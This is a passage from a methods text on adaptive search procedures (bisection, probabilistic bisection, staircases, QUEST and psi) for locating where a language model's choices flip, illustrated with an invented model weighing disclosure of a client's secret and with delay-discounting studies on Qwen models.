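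In *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task* (2014), Koffarnus and Bickel varied the delay instead. The person chooses between half of a sum now and the whole sum later. The delay starts at three weeks and moves to two years or one day, depending on the answer, according to *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*. Five answers distinguish 32 delays between one hour and 25 years. A sixth question raises the number to 64, according to *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*. Koffarnus and Bickel concluded that their task, which takes less than a minute, was a viable and rapid way to measure how steeply a person discounts the future.

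The Global Preferences Survey measures patience with five two-option questions, choosing each new question based on the earlier answers. Falk, Becker and colleagues collected the data through the 2012 Gallup World Poll for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. The series is a bisection tree, although economists call it a "staircase". Five answers lead to one of 32 end points, and the questions never return to a range that an earlier answer ruled out, whereas a true staircase can return to one.

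### When the range or the single flip is wrong

Bisection gives the right result if the flip point lies in the starting range, the choice changes only once, and every answer is reliable.

Bisection does not check that the flip point lies within the range. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* describes a titration in which each offer is halfway between the last immediate sum the person accepted and the last one they rejected. The upper end is the maximum value until the person accepts an offer, and the lower end is zero until they reject one. These ends are safe with people, who have no reason to wait for money they could have at once. For a value dilemma, the ends are only guesses. If the invented model disclosed only above $50 million, it would keep the secret in every question, and the search would close in on $10 million, the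 top of the range. Asking at both ends first adds two questions and would reveal the problem.

Models sometimes give the same answer throughout a range. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), a model decides which of seven logarithmically spaced sure amounts it would accept in place of a gamble. A second round tests evenly spaced amounts between the accepted and rejected ones, and the midpoint of the final gap is the estimate. This method closely resembles bisection but cuts the range into several parts at a time. When the researchers tried to change the model's personality traits, it often accepted or rejected every amount, which left no gap to refine.

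A model may also change its choice more than once. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) analysed a model's choices only if it switched consistently between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Those models are now old, and several current ones switch cleanly on the token ladder that Mikaelson and colleagues used. Still, an experimenter needs to check for repeated switching, and bisection cannot detect it. Every question falls between the highest stake at which the model kept the secret and the lowest at which it disclosed it, so the answers can never contradict each other. Even a model that answered at random would produce an orderly search and a narrow final range.

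A local quirk, such as the refusal of round sums that Cedro and colleagues found, can also send the search into the wrong half of the range. In the example, the first amount tested is exactly $10,000. If the model treats that sum differently from nearby sums, repeating the question won't help, because the quirk will affect every repeat. Starting from less regular end points, such as $13 and $8.7 million, keeps the first few midpoints away from round sums.

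### How one wrong answer traps the search

Inconsistent answers can mislead the search even when the starting range contains the flip point and the choice curve rises smoothly. At $10,000, the invented model usually keeps the secret, which correctly indicates that the flip point is higher. But it discloses the secret 27% of the time, and the search then continues in the wrong half of the range. The table shows both cases, assuming the model gives its more likely answer to every later question.

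| Question | First answer "keep" | Range left | First answer "disclose" | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000: keep | $10,000 to $10 million | $10,000: disclose | $10 to $10,000 |
| 2 | $316,000: disclose | $10,000 to $316,000 | $316: keep | $316 to $10,000 |
| 3 | $56,200: disclose | $10,000 to $56,200 | $1,780: keep | $1,780 to $10,000 |
| 4 | $23,700: disclose | $10,000 to $23,700 | $4,220: keep | $4,220 to $10,000 |
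| 5 | $15,400: keep | $15,400 to $23,700 | $6,490: keep | $6,490 to $10,000 |

The search that started with an error ends with an estimate of about $8,060, roughly half the true flip point of $15,850. More questions would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. The model would probably keep the secret at each new stake, so the estimate would rise towards $10,000 but could never pass it. After ten answers, the range might run from $9,870 to $10,000.

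The search can still go wrong after a correct first answer. At $23,700, the model keeps the secret 29% of the time, which would confine the rest of the search to amounts above the flip point. At $15,400, its answer is close to 50/50. The chance that all five answers point in the right direction is about 25%, so the final range does not contain the flip point in about three searches out of four. The width 6/2^n measures how far the search has progressed and is not a confidence interval.

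Bisection works much better when the model's choices flip sharply. If the spread of the choice curve were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the first four answers would be almost certain, and only the answer at $15,400 would be in doubt. Bisection can therefore safely narrow the range until it is about as wide as the zone where the answers vary.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switch sharply enough for bisection. On the token ladder, four questions would have been enough to find the gap between rungs where each of them switched. Claude Opus 5 would be harder to search, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that its flip point moved by 0.95 tokens, almost a whole rung, depending on whether the sure amount or the gamble came first. The order made no difference for the other three. A search that always lists the options in the same order finds the flip point for that order only. If the order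 changes at random from question to question, the answers come from two different choice curves, and the search may go wrong even if each curve is sharp.

### Making each answer more reliable

The simplest remedy is to ask several times at each stake and follow the majority. With five repeats at $10,000, the chance of moving in the wrong direction falls from 27% to about 12%. The chance that the first four steps are all correct rises from 48% to 74%. At $15,400, five repeats reduce the chance of an error only from 48% to 47%, but an error that close to the flip point has little effect on the estimate.

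Greedy decoding (temperature zero), in which the model always produces its most probable next word, can also remove the randomness. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used this setting for psychology experiments on 35 models, including one on delayed rewards. If the answer is a single word with no reasoning before it, greedy decoding turns the choice curve into a step at the 50% point. The invented model would always keep the secret at $10,000, and bisection would converge on $15,850, but the experimenter would learn nothing about the spread. If the model reasons before it answers, greedy decoding can also produce a decision that the model rarely reaches when its words are sampled.

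Another option is to read the probabilities of the two answers directly, if the model's provider makes them available. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares these probabilities with sampled choices in a test where a model shops for nappies at different prices. Over 1,000 runs per price, the average variance was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices. The competitor's price was 30 cents, and the choices varied most slightly above it, at 34 cents. The probabilities varied much less at 34 cents.

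A long search may be unnecessary if the model's choice probabilities are available. For the invented model, the log odds of disclosure are −1 at s = 4 and 4 at s = 5. A straight line through those two points crosses zero at s = 4.2, the true flip point. This shortcut assumes the choice curve is logistic, so a third question near the estimate is a sensible check.

An experimenter who can only sample answers should at least retest the ends of the final range. In the trapped search, the upper end is $10,000, where the model supposedly discloses the secret. If the experimenter asks 20 more times at that amount, the model will keep the secret in about 15 of the answers. The search can then resume above $10,000.

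### Probabilistic bisection

Majority votes make errors rarer, but a search that discards half of the range cannot recover from the errors that remain. Probabilistic bisection instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible flip points. Each answer moves some of the probability from one side of the tested stake to the other, without ruling out any part of the range.

Horstein introduced probabilistic bisection in 1963 in work on communication over noisy channels, and Burnashev and Zigangirov later analysed a version that works on a grid of points. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) set out the basic procedure in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*. The experimenter begins with a prior distribution, for instance a uniform one over the range of s, and asks at its median. If p is the probability that an answer points in the right direction,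 the experimenter then multiplies the density on the side the answer points to by 2p and the density on the other side by 2(1 − p). The total remains 1 because each side held half of the probability. The experimenter asks the next question at the new median.

Plain bisection from a uniform prior is the case p = 1, which multiplies one side by 2 and the other by zero. With p = 0.7, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6. The next table starts from the same mistake at $10,000 and again assumes the more likely answer at each later stake.

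| Question | Stake | Answer | Probability of a flip point below $10,000 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | disclose | 70% | $1,390 |
| 2 | $1,390 | keep | 58% | $5,690 |
| 3 | $5,690 | keep | 41% | $28,100 |
| 4 | $28,100 | disclose | 58% | $7,590 |
| 5 | $7,590 | keep | 41% | $17,400 |

By the fourth question, the search is back above $10,000. After five answers, the median is $17,400, whereas plain bisection was stuck at $8,060. The median is so close to the true value partly by luck. The distribution is still very wide, with half of its probability between about $5,500 and $303,000, but it represents what five unreliable answers reveal far better than plain bisection's range of $6,490 to $10,000.

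*Distance-Penalized Active Learning Using Quantile Search* (2015) generalises bisection from the median to other points of the distribution, for cases where moving between test points carries a penalty. Changing the stake in a prompt carries no such penalty, so the median is a reasonable choice for language models.

The experimenter has to supply p, and the result depends on it. If p is too close to 1, the search behaves almost like plain bisection and recovers slowly from a mistake. If p is too close to one half, each answer changes the distribution very little. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) proposes a Bayesian model that does not require the error rate in advance.

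A harder problem is that p is not constant. The invented model's answer points in the right direction 99.8% of the time at $316,000, 73% at $10,000 and 52% at $15,400. Karp and Kleinberg studied a more similar search, in which the probability of landing heads rises along a row of coins and the task is to find where it passes a target. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) lets the accuracy vary with the point tested, so that an answer close to the flip point counts for less. However, the update formulas need that accuracy as an input, and for a language model it depends on the flip point and the spread, which are both unknown at the start.

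Frazier and colleagues avoid this difficulty by repeating the question at each stake until the direction is clear. They score each answer as +1 or −1 and keep a running total. After m answers, the repeats stop if the total is at least

k_m = √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

in either direction, where γ is a number that the experimenter chooses. The probability of going the wrong way is then at most γ/2. The winning direction counts as a single answer in the probabilistic search, with a value of p that is now safe to assume.

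With γ = 0.2, which limits the risk of an error to 10%, the test needs at least eight answers, even if they are unanimous. At $10,000, the invented model's expected total reaches the limit after about 50 answers. At $15,400, where the split is 52 to 48, it takes about 24,000. Close to the flip point, an experimenter would therefore have to stop long before the test finished and accept a wider range.

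Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance between the median and the true value shrinks exponentially with the number of stakes tested, but much more slowly with the total number of answers, T. The error falls at a rate slightly slower than 1/√T, though arbitrarily close to it, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers. Bisection halves the range rapidly only while the answers are reliable.

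### Finding the price of a delay

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* applies plain bisection to choices between money now and more money later. The 27 items come from a questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues used to compare heroin-dependent people with other adults. For each item, the researchers fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then searched for the later sum at which the model's choice flipped. Each search took up to 20 steps and capped the later sum at 20 times the immediate one.

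They converted each flip point into a discount rate, k, which measures how quickly a reward loses value with delay. In the model they used, a reward A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. If S is the immediate sum and L is the later sum at the flip point, the two have equal value when

k = (L/S − 1)/D.

In one item, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. The formula gives (925/47 − 1)/160, or about 0.117 per day. This flip point is just below the search's upper limit of $940.

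The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models. Each played either a 35-year-old with a stable job (the default persona) or a 36-year-old heroin user in treatment. The models answered in one word or after brief reasoning:

| Model and persona | Answer | Items with a flip point, of 27 | Mean k | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, default | one word | 26 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| 4B, heroin user | one word | 24 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
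| 4B, default | after reasoning | 10 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| 4B, heroin user | after reasoning | 3 | 0.226 | 0.117 |
| 8B, default | one word | 8 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| 8B, heroin user | one word | 9 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| 8B, default | after reasoning | 12 | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| 8B, heroin user | after reasoning | 13 | 0.051 | 0.012 |

These rates differ sharply from those the original questionnaire gave. When the models answered the 27 items as written, they looked unusually patient, with estimated rates between 0.0016 and 0.0041, compared with 0.013 for Kirby's control group and 0.025 for the heroin-dependent group. But in the searches, the median rate was above that of the human controls in six of the eight conditions. The researchers conclude that the models have no stable, coherent preference about time.

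The missing flip points complicate the comparison. If a model never flipped, even at 20 times the immediate sum, the researchers recorded "no boundary found" and treated this as extreme impatience. With reasoning, for example, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week and mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Such a flip point is censored, meaning that the discount rate must be above 19/D for a delay of D days (2.7 per day for one week), but its exact value is unknown.

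The averages exclude items without a flip point. For Qwen3-4B with the default persona, reasoning increased the number of these items from one to 17. They were the items on which the model was least willing to wait, so the mean rate fell from 0.076 to 0.043. The researchers rightly interpret the change as a stronger preference for immediate money, although a lower mean rate would normally suggest greater patience.

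In another condition, "no boundary" can't always mean impatience. After reasoning as a heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions, yet 14 items had no flip point. At least nine of those 14 must therefore be items on which the model had agreed to wait for the original sum. In one case, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 at once, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. The flip point for that item, if there is one, is below the range that any titration for people would test. Recording whether the search reached the top or the bottom of the range without a flip would distinguish impatience from this willingness to wait.

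The researchers also take the sharpness of the flips as a sign of incoherence, because a difference of one dollar could reverse a decision. That inference is weak because they used greedy decoding, which made the model give a fixed answer to each question. Any chooser with fixed answers and a single threshold will flip between two neighbouring sums, and a search that continues to the nearest dollar will find them. Ten halvings narrow an $893 range ($47 to $940) to less than a dollar.

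The variation in k between items is more informative, because a model that followed the discounting formula would have the same k on every item. In the first row of the table, the highest k was 0.657, more than 30 times the median. A simple rule can also make k vary widely, so this variation doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose erratically. For example, a model that ignored the delay and accepted the later sum whenever it was at least 50% larger would have a k of 0.071 for a delay of seven days and 0.003 for 160 days. Comparing the flip points across delays would show whether a model used such a rule.

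The model's written reasoning is stronger evidence against a stable preference. At both $924 and $925, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 today in almost identical words, then gave opposite answers. Nothing in its stated reasons explains the flip point in that item.

The researchers ran one search per item in each condition. They used greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answer and could not have measured how firm each choice was. They note that behaviour might differ when answers are sampled, as they usually are when people use these models. Asking about a few more sums, such as five and ten times the immediate one, would have tested whether the choice changed only once. Rewording the prompts slightly would have shown how much each flip point depended on the wording.

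## Staircases: stepping up and down around the flip point

Unlike a bisection search, a staircase can return to a range it has left, so later answers can undo the effect of a wrong one.

The staircase method dates from the 1940s. Researchers used it in military tests to find the best height from which to drop a bomb, and Dixon and Mood published a way to analyse the data in 1948. Georg von Békésy used the same idea in 1947 to measure hearing. Anaesthetists use it to find the dose that works in half of patients. According to *Staircase bioassay* (1991), a staircase can reach the same standard error as a fixed set of levels with as few as one-fifth of the subjects.

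Cornsweet (1962), in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, explains the procedure with a listener and a click. If the listener hears the click, the next one is softer, and if not, the next one is louder. In the example of the secret, "disclose" takes the place of "I heard it":

1. Choose a starting stake and a step size.
2. Ask the question. If the model discloses the secret, lower the stranger's loss by one step. If it keeps the secret, raise the loss by one step.
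3. Write down the stake at every reversal, where the direction changes.
4. Stop after a number of reversals set in advance. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends at least six or eight.
5. Discard the early trials, which depend mostly on where the staircase started, and average the stakes at the remaining reversals.

### A sharp chooser and a gradual one

Suppose first that the invented model is a sharp chooser, which always discloses above s = 4.2 ($15,850) and never below it. A staircase that starts at s = 6 ($1 million) with steps of 0.5 visits these stakes:

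6, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4, 4.5, 4.

The model discloses at the first four stakes, then keeps the secret at s = 4, the first reversal. After that, the staircase alternates between 4.5 and 4. The mean of the reversals is 4.25, or about $17,800, which is 12% too high. The average should use an even number of reversals, as Levitt advises, so that peaks and valleys count equally. Averaging three reversals, at 4, 4.5 and 4, would give 4.17.

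Continuing the staircase would not improve this estimate. Any sharp chooser with a flip point between $10,000 and $31,600 would produce the same seven stakes and the same mean. With a fixed step, the error for a sharp chooser can reach half a step, which here is a factor of 1.8 in dollars.

The gradual version of the model, with a spread of 0.2, sometimes gives its less likely answer. It does so in the next run by disclosing at $10,000, the same answer that trapped the bisection search, and then gives its more likely answer every time.

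| Question | Stake | P(disclose) | Answer | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million (s = 6) | 99.99% | disclose | |
| 2 | $316,000 (5.5) | 99.8% | disclose | |
| 3 | $100,000 (5) | 98% | disclose | |
| 4 | $31,600 (4.5) | 82% | disclose | |
| 5 | $10,000 (4) | 27% | disclose | |
| 6 | $3,160 (3.5) | 3% | keep | yes |
| 7 | $10,000 (4) | 27% | keep | |
| 8 | $31,600 (4.5) | 82% | disclose | yes |
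| 9 | $10,000 (4) | 27% | keep | yes |
| 10 | $31,600 (4.5) | 82% | disclose | yes |
| 11 | $10,000 (4) | 27% | keep | yes |
| 12 | $31,600 (4.5) | 82% | disclose | yes |

The unlikely answer adds two questions, because the staircase drops to $3,160, where the model almost certainly keeps the secret, and then climbs back. On the log10 scale, all six reversals average 4.17 ($14,700) and the last four average 4.25 ($17,800). Plain bisection ended at about $8,060 after the same unlikely answer.

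The formula for the choice curve also gives the staircase's long-run behaviour. Once the starting point no longer matters, about 81% of the questions fall at $10,000 or $31,600, the stakes on either side of the flip point. The average stake is s = 4.20, almost exactly the true flip point. The steps are as coarse as before, but the gradual chooser's mixed answers show where the flip point lies between those two stakes. The average from a single run of a dozen questions will still vary around that value.

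### Why the staircase settles at 50%

Let p be the probability of disclosing at the current stake and Δ the step size. The stake falls by Δ with probability p and rises by Δ with probability 1 − p, so its average movement is

Δ(1 − p) − Δp = Δ(1 − 2p).

The average movement is zero only when p is one half. It is about 0.32 downwards at $31,600, where p is 0.82, and about 0.23 upwards at $10,000, where p is 0.27. On both sides, the staircase drifts back towards the flip point.

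A staircase for a choice between two values has to find the 50% point, where the model picks each value half the time. *Using the standard staircase to measure the point of subjective equality* gives the same target for perception experiments that measure the strength at which two stimuli seem equal.

Many perceptual tasks, unlike value choices, have a correct answer. For example, a listener might have to say which of two intervals contained a tone. Someone who hears nothing still guesses correctly half the time, so 50% correct means that the tone was inaudible. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes that a simple staircase in such a task settles around chance performance. Psychophysicists therefore aim higher, often at 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

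One way to do this is to lower the stimulus only after two correct answers in a row and to raise it after any error. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the probability of moving down is p². The staircase settles where moving down and moving up are equally likely:

p² = 0.5, so p = √0.5 = 0.707.

Requiring three correct answers in a row moves the target to 79.4%, and four moves it to 84.1%.

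Another way is to use steps of different sizes. If U is the step up after an error and D is the step down after a correct answer, the average movement is zero when

U(1 − p) = Dp, so U/D = p/(1 − p).

For a 75% target, the step up must be three times the step down. For a 70.7% target, the ratio is 2.41 to 1. *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations* (2024) used this ratio in a task where people identified speech sounds in noise. In simulations, these weighted steps have a small advantage over the two-in-a-row rule.

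An experimenter who borrows a staircase program from a perception laboratory should check which response rate it targets. With the two-in-a-row rule, a staircase on the invented model would settle at about $23,800, where the model discloses 70.7% of the time. Reporting that stake as the flip point would overstate it by half.

The same rule is useful for measuring the spread. The mirror-image rule, which raises the stake only after the model keeps the secret twice in a row, settles at 29.3%, or about $10,600. On the scale s, the two targets are 4.376 and 4.024. For a logistic curve, they lie 1.76 spreads apart, so

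b = (4.376 − 4.024)/1.76 = 0.2.

In a hearing experiment, Levitt had five listeners judge whether a sound came from the left or the right, and compared two pairs of staircases for estimating the spread. One pair aimed at 29.3% and 70.7%, and the other at 15.9% and 84.1%. The two pairs gave similar average estimates, 13.9 and 13.5 microseconds of delay between the ears. The wider pair needed more trials per test (76 compared with 60), but for an equal number of trials its error variance was about 30% lower. Answers close to the flip point give little information about the spread, because both sharp and gradual choosers are near 50% there.

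### Starting point, step size and stopping

The best starting stake is near the expected flip point, since the questions on the way there contribute little. If the invented model's staircase starts at $1 million, it uses four questions before the first stake below the flip point. A bad start wastes queries, but the staircase can still reach the flip point. If the model disclosed only above $50 million, beyond the range of the bisection search, the staircase would climb that far and get its first "disclose" at $100 million, on the fifth question.

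A staircase can also step outside the range of possible values. *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) measured how well people followed moving sounds. After one participant made repeated errors, the procedure reached a negative speed, and the researchers had to exclude three staircases. Equal steps in dollars could similarly lead to a negative loss. Logarithmic steps avoid this, but the stakes may still become absurdly small or large. An experimenter therefore needs to set a limit at which the staircase stops and the flip point is recorded as censored.

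Cornsweet suggests a step size that produces no more than two to four identical answers before each reversal. Larger steps make the staircase jump back and forth across the flip point, so a shift in the flip point may go unnoticed. Smaller steps lead to long series of predictable answers. With steps of 0.05, the staircase from $1 million would need 36 questions to reach the flip point.

Shrinking the steps during the run lets a staircase approach the flip point quickly and still estimate it finely. In 1951, Robbins and Monro proposed setting each step to a constant divided by the trial number. Levitt gives the best constant as 0.5 divided by the slope of the choice curve at the 50% point. For a logistic curve that slope is 1/(4b), so the constant is 2b. For the invented model the constant is 0.4, and the steps are 0.4, 0.2, 0.13 and so on.

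This schedule is efficient near the flip point but very slow elsewhere. Starting from $1 million, the shrinking steps would take about 50 questions to cover the distance of 1.8. Levitt warns that a first step twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the best size reduces it by almost 100%, so an experimenter who is unsure should start with the larger step.

A more practical schedule changes the step size according to the answers. Levitt suggests halving the step after the first, third, seventh and fifteenth runs, where a run is a series of steps in one direction. If the experimenter already roughly knows the flip point and the spread, halving once, after the third run, works nearly as well as the Robbins–Monro schedule.

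For a sharp chooser, halving the step at every reversal removes the half-step error. After 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4, the stakes would be 4.25, 4.125, 4.1875 and 4.25, already close to 4.2. But for a gradual chooser, an early chance answer can shrink the steps while the staircase is still far from the flip point. In *Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Kaernbach stops shrinking the steps after the fourth reversal because people's thresholds drift over time, whereas computer simulations usually assume they stay fixed.

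PEST (parameter estimation by sequential testing), which Taylor and Creelman published in 1967, can enlarge the steps as well as shrink them. The experimenter repeats a question at one stake until the share of positive answers is clearly outside a band around the target, then changes the stake. For instance, the invented model discloses 82% of the time at $31,600, so enough repeats would show that this stake is too high for a 50% target. Separate rules set the size of the next step. Larger steps help most when the flip point shifts during the test or when the steps have become small too soon. Levitt found PEST hard to evaluate because it combines several rules whose effects are difficult to separate.

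The experimenter must also decide which trials to average. Cornsweet's example averages ten trials after the third reversal, and he reports that a total of 20 to 25 trials often gives a fairly reliable threshold. *Perceptual learning in contour detection transfer across changes in contour path* (2024) discards the first seven reversals and takes the geometric mean of the next eight. The geometric mean is also right for dollars, because it corresponds to the ordinary mean on the scale s. The geometric mean of $10,000 and $31,600 is $17,800, whereas the arithmetic mean is $20,800.

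Kaernbach prefers to average every stake after the fourth reversal, including the stake the next trial would have used. He recalls only slight differences between averaging methods in published comparisons. Levitt cites sampling studies in which averaging peaks and valleys did better than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood when there were fewer than 30 trials. There is no strong case for a more complicated analysis with so little data.

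### Running two staircases at once

Cornsweet recommends running two staircases side by side, one starting above the expected threshold and one below, and randomly choosing which one supplies the next question. Each staircase adjusts only to answers to its own questions. His main concern was that people notice the pattern in a single staircase. The experimenter can also compare where the two runs settle. If they settle at different stakes, the starting point still affects the result, or the choice curve may not have a single flip point.

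*Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) used this design to find how far people could be displaced from their chosen destination in virtual reality. One staircase started at 2 metres and the other at 0.8 metres, and the test ended when both had reached five reversals.

For a sharp chooser, shifting the second staircase by half a step makes the estimate finer. Suppose the invented model is sharp again and a second staircase starts at s = 2.25. It climbs through 2.75, 3.25 and 3.75 to 4.25, where the model discloses. In the first staircase, the model kept the secret at 4. The flip point is therefore between 4 and 4.25 ($10,000 and $17,800), a range half as wide on the s scale as the one from either staircase alone.

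### Choosing the most informative question

A simple staircase uses only the latest answer to choose the next stake. Bayesian methods use all the answers so far, along with an assumption about the shape of the choice curve. QUEST is the best-known method of this type in psychophysics. It works as follows:

1. Assign a probability to every candidate flip point.
2. Assume a choice curve with a fixed spread and fixed lapse rates, so that only the flip point is unknown.
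3. Ask at the stake that is most likely to be the flip point, the rule that *Learning to Observe* (2019) describes.
4. For each candidate, calculate how probable the model's answer would be if that candidate were true. Multiply the candidate's current probability by this number, then rescale so that the total is 1.
5. Repeat until a set number of questions or a required precision, and report the centre of the distribution.

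The table shows these steps for the invented model, using only five candidates, an assumed spread of 0.2 and no lapses. A real run would use a much finer grid.

| Candidate flip point | Before | After "disclose" at $15,850 | After "keep" at $1,580 | After "keep" at $5,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,580 | 20% | 40% | 26% | 4% |
| $5,010 | 20% | 37% | 44% | 42% |
| $15,850 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 46% |
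| $50,100 | 20% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| $158,000 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

All candidate flip points are equally likely at first, so the search begins in the middle. The model discloses there, which makes the lowest candidate the most likely. Two "keep" answers at lower stakes then bring the search back to $15,850. QUEST reduces a candidate's probability more the further it lies on the wrong side of the tested stake, whereas probabilistic bisection treats all candidates on the same side alike.

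The starting probabilities can come from a quick staircase. *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025) increased a stimulus in fixed steps until participants were sure they had noticed a change. It then checked the result and used it as the starting estimate for QUEST.

A related method, Best PEST, estimates the threshold by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the answers so far most probable. Its inventor, Pentland, found it considerably less variable than the standard staircase.

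The psi method treats the spread as unknown too, so it keeps a probability for each combination of flip point and spread. Before each question, a program calculates, for each available stake, how these probabilities would change after either answer and how much uncertainty would remain on average. The experimenter then asks at the stake with the lowest expected uncertainty.

The most informative stake depends on what is still unknown. Suppose the spread is known to be 0.2 and the flip point is equally likely to be s = 4.0 or s = 4.4. Or suppose the flip point is known to be s = 4.2 and the spread is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Both cases start with one bit of uncertainty, and the table shows how much of it one answer removes on average.

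| Next stake | Flip point unknown | Spread unknown |
|---|---|---|
| $15,850 (s = 4.2) | 0.16 bits | 0 bits |
| $39,800 (s = 4.6) | 0.07 bits | 0.08 bits |
| $100,000 (s = 5.0) | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits |

A question at the flip point gives no information about the spread, because curves with different spreads all predict an even split there. The psi method therefore places some questions away from the flip point while the spread is uncertain. Levitt similarly found that, for a curve based on the normal distribution, questions at the midpoint are best for estimating the midpoint, and questions 1.57 standard deviations to either side are best for estimating the spread. Questions one standard deviation to either side are a good compromise for estimating both.

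*ALINE* (2025) contrasts two later versions, QUEST+, which chooses questions to learn about all the parameters of the curve, and psi-marginal, which focuses on those the experimenter cares about. In a study of flip points, psi-marginal could allow for an unknown lapse rate without asking questions just to measure it.

DOSE, or dynamically optimized sequential experimentation, applies the same principle in economics. It estimates the parameters of a person's preferences, such as how strongly they dislike risk or losses, and how consistently they choose. A program starts with a probability for each combination of parameter values, asks the question that should reveal the most about them, uses the answer to update the probabilities, and repeats. Several amounts can change from one question to the next. In the example of the secret, the stranger's loss and the harm to the client could both vary,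 which would help to separate the weights the model gives them.

### When the assumed curve is wrong

The efficiency of the Bayesian methods depends on their assumptions. *Contrast detection is enhanced by deterministic, high-frequency transcranial alternating current stimulation* (2023) lists the settings fixed before a QUEST run: the steepness of the curve, a 1% rate of blind responses and a 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options. None of these settings would suit a choice between two values, which has no correct answer.

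If the assumed spread is too small, each answer shifts the estimate too much. Suppose the gradual model discloses at $10,000, and the program compares flip points of s = 3.8 and s = 4.2. With the correct spread of 0.2, this answer multiplies the odds of the lower flip point over the higher one by 2.7. With an assumed spread of 0.02, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The search then behaves much like plain bisection, and the final distribution is far narrower than the answers justify.

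An unexpected lapse can do similar damage. If the invented model once keeps the secret at $1 million, a program that allows for no lapses multiplies the odds of a flip point at s = 6.2 ($1.6 million) over the true one by about 5,900. If the program allows for a 2% chance that the model keeps the secret regardless of the stake, the factor falls to about 37. In a simple staircase, the same lapse would add one step up and one step back.

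The spread may also differ across the range. QUEST assumes that the curve keeps the same shape everywhere on the scale. *Resolution limit of the eye* (2024) tried linear, logarithmic and inverse scales of spatial frequency, but the shape varied on all three, so it used the cube root instead. Experiments that use a logarithmic scale of dollars also need to check that the curve keeps its shape.

Even the definition of the threshold can differ. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) uses a standard curve from psychophysics with

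F(z) = 1 − exp(−10^z),

where z is the distance from the threshold, divided by a slope parameter. At the threshold, z is zero and F is 63%, not 50%. An experimenter who used this curve for a moral dilemma and reported its threshold as the flip point would place it too high. The stake where F reaches 50% lies 0.16 slope units lower.

Levitt lists four common assumptions in threshold testing: that the probability of a positive answer rises with the stimulus, that the curve relating the two stays the same during the test, that it has a specific mathematical form, and that answers are independent of one another. A simple staircase needs only the first. A Bayesian method is worth the extra assumptions when queries are expensive and earlier data support the assumed curve. For a new dilemma on an unfamiliar model, a staircase is the safer first measurement, and its answers can still be used to fit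 a curve afterwards.

### Staircases and language models

No published study appears to have run an up-and-down staircase on a language model's choices between values. The closest published work measures perception or ability. The runs above are calculated from an assumed choice curve, so they illustrate the procedure but are not evidence that it works on real models.

*Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021) applied Best PEST to an image-recognition network that had to identify which way the gap in a ring pointed when a simulated lens blurred the image. Each test took 30 trials, and the researchers repeated it ten times to smooth out fluctuations. This shows that an adaptive threshold test can be run on an artificial system instead of a person, but the network was not a language model and every question had a correct answer.

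Researchers have also tested thresholds in multimodal models (language models that also accept images) without a staircase. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, showed models an original image next to increasingly distorted copies until a model reported a difference. To guard against chance answers, they accepted the first "different" only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels of distortion.

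A rising series that stops at the first "disclose" tends to stop too early. If an experimenter raised the stake for the invented model from $1,000 in steps of 0.1, such a series would end below the flip point 73% of the time. A staircase continues after the first "disclose", so later answers can correct the error.

A staircase would also fail on some of Chen and colleagues' results. In a pilot test with changes in contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported a difference in about 20% of cases in the second-strongest range of distortion but in only 8% in the strongest, where the share should have been higher. Because the share never reached 50%, a staircase would have climbed to the end of the scale. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Asking a few fixed questions across the range before starting a staircase would reveal such a pattern.

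Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used fixed contrast levels instead of a staircase. They asked models whether a pattern was visible at each of 160 levels, with 25 wordings and ten images for each combination of level and wording. This took 40,000 questions for each model and pattern size. They fitted a curve to the answers and took its 50% point. For some models, the results depended heavily on the wording, which would also be a problem with a staircase.

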